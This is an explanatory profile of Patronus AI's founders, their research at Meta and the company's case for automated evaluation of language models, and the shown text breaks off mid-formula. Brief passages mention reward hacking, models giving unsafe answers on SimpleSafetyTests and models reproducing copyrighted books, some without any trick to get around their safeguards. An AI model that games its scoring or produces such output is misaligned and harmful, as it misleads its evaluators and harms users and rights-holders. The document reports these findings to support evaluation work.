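# Anand Kannappan and Rebecca Qian, founders of Patronus AI: their work at Meta and their views on evaluating AI

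## Who the founders are and why they left Meta

Anand Kannappan, the chief executive, and Rebecca Qian, the chief technology officer, founded Patronus AI in 2023 after both had worked at Meta. The company began by testing language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. One of their best-known faults is hallucination, which means producing statements that are false or that the documents given to the model do not support. Kannappan and Qian argued at first that businesses needed automated ways to catch such faults because checking by hand was slow and expensive.

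People usually compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Since 2025 the founders have broadened their position, arguing that fixed tests must be replaced by reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated workplaces where an agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, receives a reward or a penalty for the result. In both cases the grader is often an evaluator model, a language model that developers train or prompt to grade another model's output. Both also carry a risk of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. On her personal website, Qian describes the company's mission as scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for people to check unaided.

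### Chicago, Kyber and Meta

Kannappan and Qian met while studying computer science at the University of Chicago, according to Patronus AI's *Announcing our $3M Seed Round*. Kannappan's bachelor's degree also covered economics and statistics, according to the university's entrepreneurship centre (Polsky Center's *Anand Kannappan*). He had earlier co-founded Kyber Technologies, which used AI and remote sensing data (measurements made from a distance, for instance by satellite) to predict market events. Kyber later became a hedge fund that traded futures and managed $15 million for its partners, according to the podcast host Prateek Joshi. This is presumably the same fund that a conference biography, CogX Festival's *Anand Kannappan*, describes as backed by the investor Mark Cuban and "exited" by Kannappan.

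At Meta, Kannappan worked in Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual- and augmented-reality products. It grew from 2,000 people to 20,000 while he was there, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Needs a Third-Party Benchmark. Will It Be Patronus AI?*, which drew on an interview with both founders in October 2023. He then built a machine-learning team at a company called Vertis before starting Patronus, according to Glenn Solomon's *Why Notable Capital is Excited about Patronus AI* (2024). Solomon's firm had just invested in Patronus and had presumably looked into the founders' histories. The usual account that two colleagues left Meta to start a company therefore fits Qian better than Kannappan.

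Qian worked at FAIR, Meta's laboratory for fundamental AI research. Her best-known project there was FairBERTa, a language model that she and her colleagues trained on passages rewritten to change a person's gender, race or age while keeping the rest the same, a technique called demographic perturbation. Her website has three public papers from 2022, when she was at Meta. Kannappan's work at Meta is much harder to find.

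### What explainability work involves

Kannappan worked on explainability, which covers methods for showing which inputs or internal features led a model to its prediction. The simplest methods calculate how much each input contributed to a single prediction.

In an invented example, a model predicts a 60 per cent chance that a headset owner will stop using the device next month, compared with 20 per cent for an average owner. The model's two inputs are that the owner has not switched the headset on for a fortnight and has never bought an app. It would predict 40 per cent from the first fact alone and 30 per cent from the second alone. How much of the extra 40 points is due to each fact?

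The answer depends on which fact comes first. If the model is given the idle fortnight first, that fact adds 20 points and the missing purchases add the other 20. In the opposite order, the missing purchases add 10 and the idle fortnight adds 30. A common solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, which averages each fact's contribution over the possible orders. It gives 25 points to the idle fortnight and 15 to the missing purchases, for a total of the 40 points that needed explaining.

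An engineer can use such a breakdown to find faults. If the largest share had gone to the owner's account number, something would be wrong with the model or its data. But the breakdown describes only the model, so it can't show whether a free app would keep the owner from leaving. A company needs an experiment to find that out.

Meta has described how it combines explainability with experiments on its products. *Interpretable Personalized Experimentation* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the A/B test, in which a company shows a change to a random group of users and compares their average behaviour with everyone else's. An average can hide that a change helps some people and annoys others, so Meta used models that estimate the effect on each user separately. This effect is written T = Y(1) − Y(0), the outcome with the change minus the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes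 for the same user, so the model has to predict the missing one, and the models commonly used for this are too complicated for a person to read.

The remedy was to train a second, simpler model, a decision tree, to imitate the first. The tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone clicked more than ten times in the past week. The questions sort users into segments, each with a predicted effect and a confidence interval. Product teams see a row of bars, colored green for segments the change should help, red for those it should hurt, and grey where the effect is not statistically significant.

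One team used the method on a model that chose among three login screens. The bars showed that people who had recently failed a password, or who were on a borrowed device, did best with a screen offering a choice of login methods. Active app users did best with a one-click login. The analysis also revealed that the system was recording one feature's value incorrectly during the experiment. The team fixed the error, and the findings made it possible to release the personalised login.

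That bug is better evidence for the method than the interviews Wu and colleagues held with six potential users inside Meta. All six expected the explanations to increase their confidence in the models, but confidence is easy to produce, and the interviews did not test whether anyone understood a model better. As with any explanation by imitation, the bars will also mislead where the tree copies the model badly.

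Sometimes Meta dropped the complicated model and ran the product on readable rules. In a test of two page layouts, people who seldom looked at a certain kind of media got one layout and regular viewers got the other. The launch achieved more than 80 per cent of the organisation's goal on its main measure without harming the measure it had to protect. But an exact search for the best tree of rules took two and a half hours on 100,000 data points, and the running time grew with the square of their number. Meta's experiments sometimes exceed 100 million points, for which the same search would take almost three centuries, so Wu and colleagues used faster approximations.

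### How much of the record is public

Kannappan is not one of that paper's ten authors. It shows what explainability work in his field looked like at Meta roughly when he worked there, but it isn't evidence of what he did himself.

Only short biographies describe Kannappan's work at Meta, and they differ. Patronus AI (2023) wrote in its launch announcement that he "pioneered explainable ML [machine learning] frameworks at Meta Reality Labs". Lightspeed, the venture capital firm that led the first investment, used "spearheaded" instead of "pioneered" in a post on the same day, *Building With Patronus AI* (2023). According to the CogX biography, he led "ML explainability and advanced experimentation efforts". Solomon wrote in 2024 that he used AI to improve revenue and retention. Solomon and Cahana (2026) wrote in *The Infrastructure Layer That Defines What Frontier AI Can Do* that he led early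 work in "responsible AI research and causal inference".

Most of these descriptions can be true together. Causal inference is the statistics of what causes what, and a product experiment is one way of doing it. Someone who explains why customers leave may well improve retention. "Responsible AI research" fits less well, because in 2023 BigDATAwire listed responsible AI among Qian's specialities and gave Kannappan's as interpretability and explainability. The later description may have mixed up the two careers. All the grander descriptions come from Kannappan's own company, its investors or a conference where he spoke.

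Searches of the web and preprint archives found no paper, patent or talk by Kannappan from his time at Meta. His profile page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, lists five papers, the earliest from November 2023, two months after Patronus launched. All five are also on Qian's list.

A thin public record is normal for someone who builds products, since most of that work never leaves the company. There is no good reason to doubt that Kannappan worked on explainability at Reality Labs, but nothing public supports the word "pioneered", which implies that he was early or first. By August 2022 Wu and colleagues had their method running on every Meta experiment that used black-box personalisation. A speaker biography at USENIX, an association for computing research, describes another employee, Anuj Gupta, as leading explainability products in Meta's advertising business.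 Perhaps Kannappan introduced such methods within Reality Labs, which would be a respectable achievement but a smaller one than "pioneered" suggests.

BigDATAwire, then called Datanami, first reported that Kannappan had worked at Meta AI, then published a correction saying he had worked in Reality Labs. Meta AI was the research organisation and Reality Labs a product division, so the error presented an applied specialist as a laboratory scientist. SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI grabs $50M in funding to stress-test AI agents* (2026) contains a looser version of the same error, describing both founders as former Meta "artificial intelligence researchers".

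The discrepancy is smaller for Qian. According to the launch announcement, she led "responsible NLP research at Meta AI" (NLP, or natural language processing, is the processing of human language by computers). The episode description for a joint interview on Solomon's podcast Founder Real Talk (2024) goes further, saying both founders held "AI leadership roles at Meta". Qian's own website describes her role only as "a researcher at Meta AI (FAIR)". *How do millions of simulated worlds teach AI to think?* (Solomon and Cahana, 2026), a later podcast page, similarly calls her a "former fundamental NLP researcher". The announcement may still be accurate, since one can lead a research project without managing anybody. But a reader would probably take it to mean that she ran Meta's research in this area, which her own account does not claim, so her account is safer to use.

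### ChatGPT and the decision to start a company

The founders have given much the same explanation each time for why they started Patronus. Both had found model output hard to evaluate, Qian in research and Kannappan in applied work, and then OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022.

Qian told BigDATAwire that she had been seeing hallucinations, biases and factual errors "on the research side at Meta", and that after ChatGPT's release this was "no longer just a research problem". Businesses using these models would run into the same faults, and few of them had a research lab to help.

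Kannappan's account centers on a conversation with his younger brother, who worked in finance and told him that his employer had banned ChatGPT. Kannappan took this as a sign of how big the issue had become. He said companies wanted to use language models "in an automated way in production" but had great difficulty catching the failures. In a later interview for AWS's *How Patronus AI helps enterprises boost their confidence in generative AI*, he said large firms in regulated industries worry that "if a mistake happens, it puts their reputation at risk", and perhaps their customers too.

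The anecdote is weaker evidence than Kannappan suggests. A financial firm may ban a chatbot because it gives wrong answers, but it may also fear that staff will paste confidential data into another company's service, which better testing of the answers would not prevent. Kannappan did not give the employer's reasons. Qian's reasoning is stronger because it rests on faults she had encountered in her own work and on the fact that ordinary businesses were starting to use the same kind of model.

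Neither founder spells out that explainability and evaluation are different jobs. The headset model's prediction can be checked after a month, when the owner has either stopped using the headset or not, and the engineer's remaining question is why the model made that prediction. A language model's summary of a contract has no such outcome to check against. Somebody has to decide whether the summary is right before asking how the model produced it, and has to do this for thousands of summaries. Patronus took on that job, which was closer to Qian's research than to Kannappan's.

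Qian left Meta in April 2023, which fits BigDATAwire's description of Patronus that October as a six-month-old company. Patronus launched publicly on 14 September 2023 with software that scored models' answers, generated difficult test cases and compared models. In the announcement, Kannappan said that the models on offer "remain inadequately vetted and tested in real-world scenarios". Patronus AI's *Research and engineering under one roof* lists three funding rounds totalling $70 million: a $3 million seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners in September 2023, a $17 million Series A led by Notable Capital in May 2024 and a $50 million Series B led by Greenfield Partners in June 2026.

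## Qian's research at Meta on fairness and evaluation

Language models learn social associations from their training text, which is unbalanced. By one estimate, 70 per cent of Wikipedia's gendered sentences refer to men. The training data for PaLM, a large Google model, had five and a half times as many he/him pronouns as she/her ones. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) tried to weaken associations such as "women like shopping" by rewriting the text and training a model on the result. Qian was the first of the paper's six authors. Meta AI's announcement of the work, *Introducing two new datasets to help measure fairness and mitigate AI bias* (2022), lists her as a research engineer.

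The models involved, which are not chatbots, learn by filling in missing words. After further training, they sort text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews.

### Rewriting the training data

Earlier researchers had rewritten text with word lists and grammar rules, but these easily go wrong in English. "Black" and "white" often refer to colours rather than race, and "her" becomes "him" in some places and "his" in others. In one test sentence, a woman "bent over to kiss her friends cheek" before sliding in next to her. Making the woman a man means changing "she" and the first "her" but keeping the last "her", which refers to the friend. AugLy, a rule-based tool, produced "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek" and also turned the friend into a man. Another tool, TextFlint, changed nothing. The model that Qian and her colleagues built wrote "He bent over to kiss his friends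 cheek" and kept the friend a woman.

The researchers trained that model on text from 524 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), who rewrote passages from Wikipedia, books and existing language datasets over five months. The researchers found suitable passages with a list of 785 demographic terms and software that spots names. Workers marked the words that revealed someone's gender, race or age, then rewrote the passage to change that attribute. The dataset, PANDA, has 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten text. Seventy per cent of the rewrites change gender, largely because English pronouns mark gender, and race and age account for about 15 per cent each.

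The researchers then trained BART, an existing model that turns one text into another, on these pairs and called the result the perturber. It receives a passage, the word to change and the new attribute, and has to rewrite everything that depends on that word. They compared its output, and that of AugLy and TextFlint, with human rewrites using BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases two texts share. The perturber scored 86.7, AugLy 80.6 and TextFlint 72.3. Given a long passage about Queen Victoria's quarrels with her mother, the perturber changed her to King Victor and kept the pronouns consistent throughout. The rewritten history is false, and Qian and colleagues advised against using the method on data for detecting misinformation.

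Finally, they ran the perturber over the 160GB of text used to train RoBERTa, a widely used language model from 2019. In each stretch of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), they picked a demographic word and a new attribute at random. The rewritten text replaced the original, so the corpus stayed the same size. They trained FairBERTa on the rewritten corpus using 256 graphics processors, and also trained a FairBERTa and a matching RoBERTa on a 16GB subset.

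### What the bias tests showed

Qian and colleagues compared the models on three sets of existing tests. WEAT and SEAT check whether certain topics, such as occupations, are closer in a model's internal representations to words such as "he" than to words such as "she". HolisticBias puts descriptions of people into template sentences and compares the probabilities the model assigns to those sentences. CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and measures how often the model assigns the more stereotyped one a higher probability. The ideal score on CrowS-Pairs is 50, while lower scores are better on the other two sets.

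| Test (per cent) | RoBERTa, 16GB | FairBERTa, 16GB | RoBERTa, 160GB | FairBERTa, 160GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT/SEAT, significant tests | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
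| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |

The gender results all favour FairBERTa, with a large fall in significant WEAT/SEAT tests, from 60.0 to 36.7 per cent. But with 160GB of data, FairBERTa did worse than RoBERTa on HolisticBias for age and on CrowS-Pairs for race, even though the other tests showed an improvement on race. The age results are odd, because with 16GB the HolisticBias result improved and the CrowS-Pairs result got much worse, while with 160GB HolisticBias got worse and CrowS-Pairs improved. Qian and colleagues suspected that the perturber handles age badly because writers express it in so many ways, including numbers. Noise in the tests may be another reason.

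The larger comparison is also less controlled than it looks, because the 160GB RoBERTa was the existing 2019 model rather than one trained alongside FairBERTa. The comparison between the 16GB models is better controlled, and the gain on HolisticBias for gender was bigger there.

FairBERTa performed as well as RoBERTa on language tasks. The larger FairBERTa model averaged 84.65 across six tasks, compared with 84.29 for RoBERTa. This was a useful finding because many earlier attempts to make models fairer had made them somewhat less accurate.

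### The fairscore

Those tests examine a model on its own. To find out whether a person's identity changes the answer in an actual task, Qian and colleagues proposed the fairscore, the share of a classifier's predictions that change when the perturber changes the demographic terms:

F = |{x ∈ X : f(x) ≠ f(x̃)}| / |X|

Here X is a set of texts that mention someone's gender, race or age, f is the classifier, and x̃ is the perturber's rewrite of the text x.

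Suppose X is 1,000 restaurant reviews, and the perturber changes "Sue's restaurant" to "Yitong's restaurant" and makes similar changes throughout. If the classification changes for 32 reviews, the fairscore is 32/1,000, or 3.2 per cent. Lower is better. Now suppose that 500 of the reviews are favourable and 500 hostile, and a broken classifier labels them all favourable. Its fairscore is a perfect zero because no labels change, yet half of them are wrong. The fairscore therefore means little without an accuracy figure, which the paper also gives. The fairscore also doesn't show which group is disadvantaged: 32 changes that all go against women count the same as 16 against them and 16 in their favour.

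The researchers also rewrote the data for fine-tuning, the further training that prepares a model for a particular task. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 160GB RoBERTa had an average fairscore of 4.66 and FairBERTa 3.57. After fine-tuning on the rewritten data, RoBERTa averaged 3.23 and FairBERTa 3.19.

For a developer who can rewrite the task data, the pretraining added almost nothing at this scale. Scores on the film-review task move in steps of 0.51, which suggests a test set of about 196 reviews. One changed prediction there would shift the five-task average by 0.10, more than twice the gap between the two models. The pretraining did more with 16GB of data, where FairBERTa scored 3.39 and RoBERTa 4.08. It could also help someone who wants one model for many tasks and can't rewrite the data for each. Fine-tuning on rewritten data took much less compute, though it lowered average task scores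 by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

Another reservation about the improvements in fairscore is that the same perturber generated both the training and test examples, so the models had been trained on the kind of change the test measured.

### Is an invariant model a fair one?

Qian and colleagues worried about "fairwashing", in which people declare a model safe after it passes a simple but incomplete test, and they cautioned that the names FairBERTa and fairscore might encourage it. They also acknowledged that fairness metrics often give conflicting results and that all of them have flaws.

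On her website Qian now summarises the work as showing that this training "resulted in demographically invariant (fairer) language models". "Fairer" is defensible, at least for gender, but "invariant" is an overstatement, because an invariant model would have a fairscore of zero and FairBERTa's best average was 3.19. "Less sensitive to demographic changes" would be more accurate.

Invariance is also the wrong goal for some tasks. The 2022 paper gave the example of hate speech, which some definitions limit to attacks on minorities, so changing the target can rightly change the label. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) extended this criticism to fairness benchmarks, finding that 32 of the 37 it reviewed reward a model for treating all groups identically. Yet a US shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a job applicant's hijab but not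 for a baseball cap, so a model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests the problem is milder, because models may recognise such differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. Making them identify the relevant differences before deciding improved their answers.

Later research has mostly added to the doubts about the metrics. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared short, artificial tests of gender bias with realistic tasks such as writing bedtime stories. The model that seemed least biased of seven on the artificial tests was the least biased on a realistic task only as often as a model picked at random would be. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, found that seven of eight models linked elite Chilean surnames with high status,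 but the strength of the link did not reliably predict bias in decisions such as hiring. Eight models are too few to settle the question, and *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites other studies in which bias inside a model did carry over to its output.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on ten recent models. Eight of the tests detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance (0.07 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). Adding six weaker models did not improve the agreement, which suggests that the tests measure different things. One test changes names and genders in yes-or-no decisions, much as the fairscore does. Two halves of its question set ranked the models in opposite orders. Each test had only 12 to 40 items, but the conflict in FairBERTa's results now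 looks like a general problem with such tests.

### Asking people to rate chatbots

Qian had also worked on the problems with relying on human judgement. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), on which she was third of six authors, compared five ways of having crowdworkers rate chatbots. In four, workers scored one chatbot or chose between two, either after every reply or for a whole conversation. In the fifth, they compared conversations that each chatbot had held with itself.

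The researchers used BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot, and three variants: one free to give shorter replies, one much smaller and one without training on dialogue. They expected the full version to win each time, so they considered a method more sensitive the more often it favoured that version. These are its win rates when workers judged which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation:

| Method (per cent) | Against shorter replies | Against smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
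|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two, every reply | 74 | 49 | 93 |
| Choose between two, whole conversation | 77 | 56 | 70 |
| Choose between two, chatbots talking to themselves | 82 | 55 | 66 |
| Score one, every reply | 55 | 59 | 64 |
| Score one, whole conversation | 58 | 60 | 71 |

A different method performed best in each column. The researchers' plausible explanation is that differences in length stand out when two conversations are side by side, while a nonsensical reply is most obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation. But their comparison assumes that the full version is better. If people simply like longer replies, a method that favours it by 82 to 18 may be detecting length rather than quality.

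Ratings of single chatbots also varied with the day the researchers collected them. Comparing two chatbots on a single question took about six hours of paid work, which helps explain the appeal of automated graders.

### Dialogue systems, agents and app crashes

Qian's other Meta papers are about locating faults. *Step by Step to Fairness* (Su, Qian and colleagues, 2023) appeared after she had left Meta, and she was second of its seven authors. The researchers reused the perturber on systems that book restaurants or find doctors. Such a system has one model that turns a request into a database query and another that writes the reply. The researchers changed the demographic terms in a request and measured how far the reply's BLEU score moved, as a fraction of the original score. They called this a fairscore too, although it is a different quantity. If the score falls from 0.20 to 0.17, for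 example, this fairscore is 0.15.

They then replaced the query with a correctly rewritten one. They attributed any drop in the fairscore to the query model and the remaining score to the reply model. According to the abstract, the bias usually comes from the reply model. The results on the Google SGD dataset support this, but those on the other dataset, Taskmaster-2, show the opposite. Some of the rewrites are also questionable. One turns a request for American food into a request for Hispanic food, which changes what the customer is ordering rather than who the customer is.

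*Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction* (Sun, Carlson and colleagues, 2022), on which Qian was third of five authors, used people to find an agent's mistakes. Crowdworkers gave commands such as "dig a moat around the fort" to an agent in a simulated world of blocks, and reported after each command whether the agent had understood it. Other workers then supplied the correct interpretation of the failures, and the system retrained the agent's language module and redeployed it. Over 22 rounds the agent became better at understanding new commands. It ran on *droidlet* (2021), an open-source platform on which Qian was fifth author.

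When workers reported a misunderstanding, they were right 89 per cent of the time, but they caught only an estimated 43 per cent of misunderstandings, a poor rate for people watching simple tasks in a toy world. Some workers tried to cheat, so the researchers kept secret some of the criteria for submitting work.

The earliest of these papers, *Debugging Crashes using Continuous Contrast Set Mining* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2019), is about Facebook app crashes rather than language models. Qian was the first of six authors. They looked for features that distinguish one group of crashes from the rest. In one group, the anomaly was build 44 of the app, which appeared 150 per cent more often than expected. A simple count would have singled out build 38, which accounted for most crashes in that group but also for most crashes overall. Engineers fixed the bug by blocking build 44.

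Existing methods handled continuous measurements, such as how long the app had been running, by dividing them into ranges and testing every range. The new method compared averages directly and ranked the differences by d = (x̄₁ − x̄₂)/s, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the groups' pooled standard deviation. It ran about 40 times faster than a version with ten ranges. The researchers judged 32 of their own tool's findings against crashes that engineers had already resolved. They rated 12 directly useful, 18 compatible with the cause but not enough to identify it, and two unhelpful. Their ratings are more credible because the results were modest.

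Qian has said her research taught her that it is hard to deploy a model with confidence when nobody can measure its behaviour. Her papers suggest a further difficulty, because several measurements of FairBERTa disagreed with each other, as did those of the chatbots.

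## The case for automated testing of language models

Checking answers by hand is slow, as Qian's chatbot study at Meta had shown, and a business choosing a language model has several candidates to compare and thousands of questions it might ask them. Kannappan said in Patronus AI's September 2023 launch announcement that evaluation had so far been "extremely inefficient and unscalable", with unreliable results.

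The founders expanded on their argument to BigDATAwire that October. Kannappan said developers were calling their models state of the art "just by cherry picking a few results", so companies did not know whom to trust. Public benchmarks were little help because most developers were training on them. A model trained on the questions can score well without being better at the task, so Patronus tested models on inputs they had not been trained on. Qian added that evaluation "should actually be continuous" rather than limited to "static test sets".

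The most convincing part of Qian's argument is a test in which Patronus gave legal reasoning questions to Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, two models that anyone can download. Mistral did better, and Llama 2 answered yes to almost every question. Qian pointed out that an enthusiastic yes is fine in a chat, but people were using the same model for legal and financial questions. She said academic tests were a poor match for that kind of work. Someone chatting with Llama 2 could easily miss its habit of saying yes, but a few dozen questions whose correct answer was no would quickly expose it.

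By the company's 2024 funding round, Qian expected testing a model to become as common as unit-testing code, according to VentureBeat. Unit tests are small automatic checks that programmers run whenever they change a program, to compare its output with the expected result. The comparison fits the routine of regular testing better than the check itself, because a model can word a correct answer in many ways.

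### How one model grades another

In automated testing, software generates test cases, the model under test answers them, an evaluator model grades each answer against its source, and the software adds up the failures.

Lynx, an evaluator model that Patronus released in 2024, is a good example. Kannappan, Qian and three co-authors designed it for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model answers from the passages found (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, *Lynx*, 2024).

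To make test cases, the researchers took questions with known answers and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, change the answers subtly so that they still looked valid but contradicted the source. One passage describes an American football game in which the Chiefs kicked a 42-yard field goal and the Rams a 41-yard one. The question is which team kicked the longest field goal, and the altered answer is "Rams". Another question is how many times larger PepsiCo's revenue was than its fixed assets, and the altered answer is "3.7%", presumably the right number with a per cent sign added.

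Lynx receives the question, the document and the answer, and returns a pass or a fail with its reasoning. An answer fails if it contradicts the document or adds information that the document doesn't contain. Lynx therefore tests faithfulness to the document rather than truth. If the search step fetches the wrong document and the answer agrees with it, the answer passes. A correct answer can also fail. When researchers gave Glider, a later Patronus evaluator, a document crediting the Harry Potter books to George R.R. Martin, it failed an answer that named J.K. Rowling. Such a test suits a bank that wants answers drawn from its own files, but a pass doesn't mean that the answer is correct.

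Ravi and colleagues trained Lynx by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used 2,400 examples, half with altered answers, and had GPT-4o write the reasoning for each. Their use of GPT-4o is a little awkward, because Patronus AI's *Lynx v2.0 is an 8B State-of-the-Art RAG hallucination detection model* describes judges such as GPT-4 as "unreliable, costly and hard to scale". But GPT-4o had an easier task than judging, since the researchers told it what was wrong with each altered answer and it only had to explain why.

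Glider is smaller, with 3.8 billion parameters, and more general. Deshpande, Ravi and colleagues (*GLIDER*, 2024) trained it to score text on any criterion the user writes. It also highlights the words that most influenced the score, which brings explainability, Kannappan's old subject, into evaluation. On FLASK, a set of answers with human ratings, Glider's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.615 and GPT-4o's at 0.610, a tie given a margin of 0.01. Across all the rating tests, GPT-4o was slightly ahead on average, with 0.548 to Glider's 0.534. That is still a good result for a model that a company could run itself without sending customer data to OpenAI.

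Three experts agreed with about 91 per cent of Glider's scores on 100 samples. But Glider marked a Turkish sentence as misinformation when it only asked whether doctors give a medicine to children under 11. Deshpande and colleagues blamed a criterion that did not cover neutral text, and advised users to over-specify their criteria. They left Glider's robustness to confusing context for future work.

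### What the founders' own studies found

The founders' most quoted evidence is that a leading model got only 19 per cent of financial questions right. It comes from a benchmark that Islam, Kannappan and colleagues (2023), in *FinanceBench*, built from 10,231 questions about 40 US public companies. Some questions ask for a single figure, such as Boeing's cost of goods sold in 2022, and others need a calculation or a judgement. The researchers tried 16 combinations of model and set-up on a sample of 150 questions and checked all 2,400 answers by hand. These are the main results:

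| Model and set-up (answers out of 150) | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, searching all filings | 29 | 104 | 17 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, searching all filings | 29 | 20 | 101 |
| Llama 2, searching the right filing | 62 | 81 | 7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, searching the right filing | 75 | 17 | 58 |
| Claude 2, filing in the prompt | 114 | 32 | 4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, filing in the prompt | 118 | 26 | 6 |
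| GPT-4-Turbo, given the right pages | 128 | 22 | 0 |

VentureBeat wrongly reported that the best model answered only 19 per cent correctly "after ingesting an entire annual report". That figure comes from a test in which software searched about 360 filings at once and passed the model whatever it found. GPT-4-Turbo got 79 per cent when the relevant filing was in its prompt. In the same article, Qian said that state-of-the-art models "only got like 90% of responses correct" in finance. The closest result to her figure is 89 per cent, which GPT-4-Turbo got when the researchers gave it the right pages and put the question first.

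The low figure has some value, since Islam and colleagues argued that searching a large collection is closer to how businesses work, and that putting whole filings into prompts was slow and expensive. But it mostly measures the search step, because the same model's score rose from 19 to 79 per cent when it was given the right filing. It also combines very different failures. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 both scored 19 per cent, but GPT-4-Turbo usually declined to answer while Llama 2 usually gave a wrong answer, which is much worse for an analyst who trusts it.

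A less famous result supports the founders' case better. When the researchers moved the question from after the filing to before it, GPT-4-Turbo's share of correct answers fell from 78 per cent to 25, and Claude 2's fell from 76 to 37. If the order of a prompt matters that much, a company can learn little about its own system from a model's published score, and has to test that system itself.

The second study, *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023), was about safety. The researchers wrote 100 prompts that almost any model should refuse, on subjects such as fraud, illegal items and self-harm. They gave the prompts to 15 models, with and without an instruction to behave safely, and three trained annotators labelled each of the 3,000 responses. Twenty per cent were unsafe. The average was 2 per cent for closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service,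 and 27 per cent for open ones. Qian told VentureBeat that open-source models had "over 20% unsafe responses" in many areas of harm, which is fair as an average, but the models varied widely. Without the safety instruction, Llama 2 gave no unsafe responses, while 69 per cent of Dolly v2's responses were unsafe. Adding the instruction cut the average for all 15 models from 25 to 16 per cent.

The third study tested whether models reproduce copyrighted books. Patronus AI's *Introducing CopyrightCatcher, the first Copyright Detection API for LLMs* (2024) describes 100 prompts, half asking for a book's first passage and half giving an excerpt to continue. A response counted as a copy if it contained at least 100 characters straight from the book. GPT-4 copied in 44 per cent of cases, Mixtral in 22, Llama 2 in 10 and Claude 2.1 in 8. The same page elsewhere gives 43 per cent for GPT-4, which is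 the average of the 60 per cent for continuations and 26 per cent for first passages reported in Quartz. VentureBeat attributed the 44 per cent to open-source models, but GPT-4 is closed.

The comparison between the models was also uneven. When asking for continuations, the researchers left the book's title out of Claude's prompts because Claude refused less often without it. Claude would probably have copied even less if the title had been included. Copying 100 characters is not necessarily infringement, as Patronus AI acknowledged, because US law allows some fair use.

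All three studies are good evidence that the models of 2023 and early 2024 needed testing. They are weaker evidence for automated grading, because people graded the answers in the first two and the third only required finding matching text.

### How newer models score

These models are now several generations old, but newer models can still reproduce books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models. According to The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word*, the researchers extracted 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 in tests in August and September 2025. Two of the four models complied without any trick to get around their safeguards. The researchers were trying to recover as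 much of each book as they could, so their percentages are not comparable with those from CopyrightCatcher, but they do show that the problem Patronus identified was real and has lasted.

In finance, researchers have moved to harder questions. Models failed about 60 per cent of the tasks in FinanceQA, a 2025 benchmark that imitates analysts' work, according to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026). This result doesn't show how much models had improved since FinanceBench, because the tasks are different and newer models have replaced the ones tested on FinanceBench. Researchers also use FinanceBench to test new methods. *AgenticRAG* (2026) used it to test a way of searching long documents, and *Bad Genius* (2026) used it to compare ways of improving an agent that runs on GPT-5.4.

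A high score on FinanceBench today would be hard to interpret, for the reason the founders gave in 2023. Its 150 sample questions have been public for three years, and newer models may well have trained on them. Patronus offers the full set only under licence, which should slow its spread into training data. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) uses 537 expert-written questions based on documents from 2024 or later, after most models' training data ended. That protection weakens as developers train on newer text.

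SimpleSafetyTests has a different limit. It can't distinguish between the safest models, because Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 already had perfect scores. Vidgen and colleagues meant a perfect score to show only that a model gave no unsafe responses to these 100 prompts, not that the model was safe.

### Can a model be trusted to grade a model?

The founders' case depends on this more than on anything else. If evaluator models are unreliable, automated testing only produces errors faster.

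Suppose a company's system gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 (5 per cent) contain hallucinations. An evaluator that catches 90 per cent of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones will catch 450 hallucinations and miss 50. It will also flag 475 of the 9,500 good answers, so fewer than half of its 925 flags will be correct. Its overall accuracy will be 94.75 per cent, slightly below the 95 per cent that a useless evaluator would get by passing every answer.

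The company would also overestimate its problem, since the evaluator flags 9.25 per cent of answers and the true rate is 5. This error is easy to correct if the company knows how often the evaluator is wrong:

p = (f − b)/(a − b)

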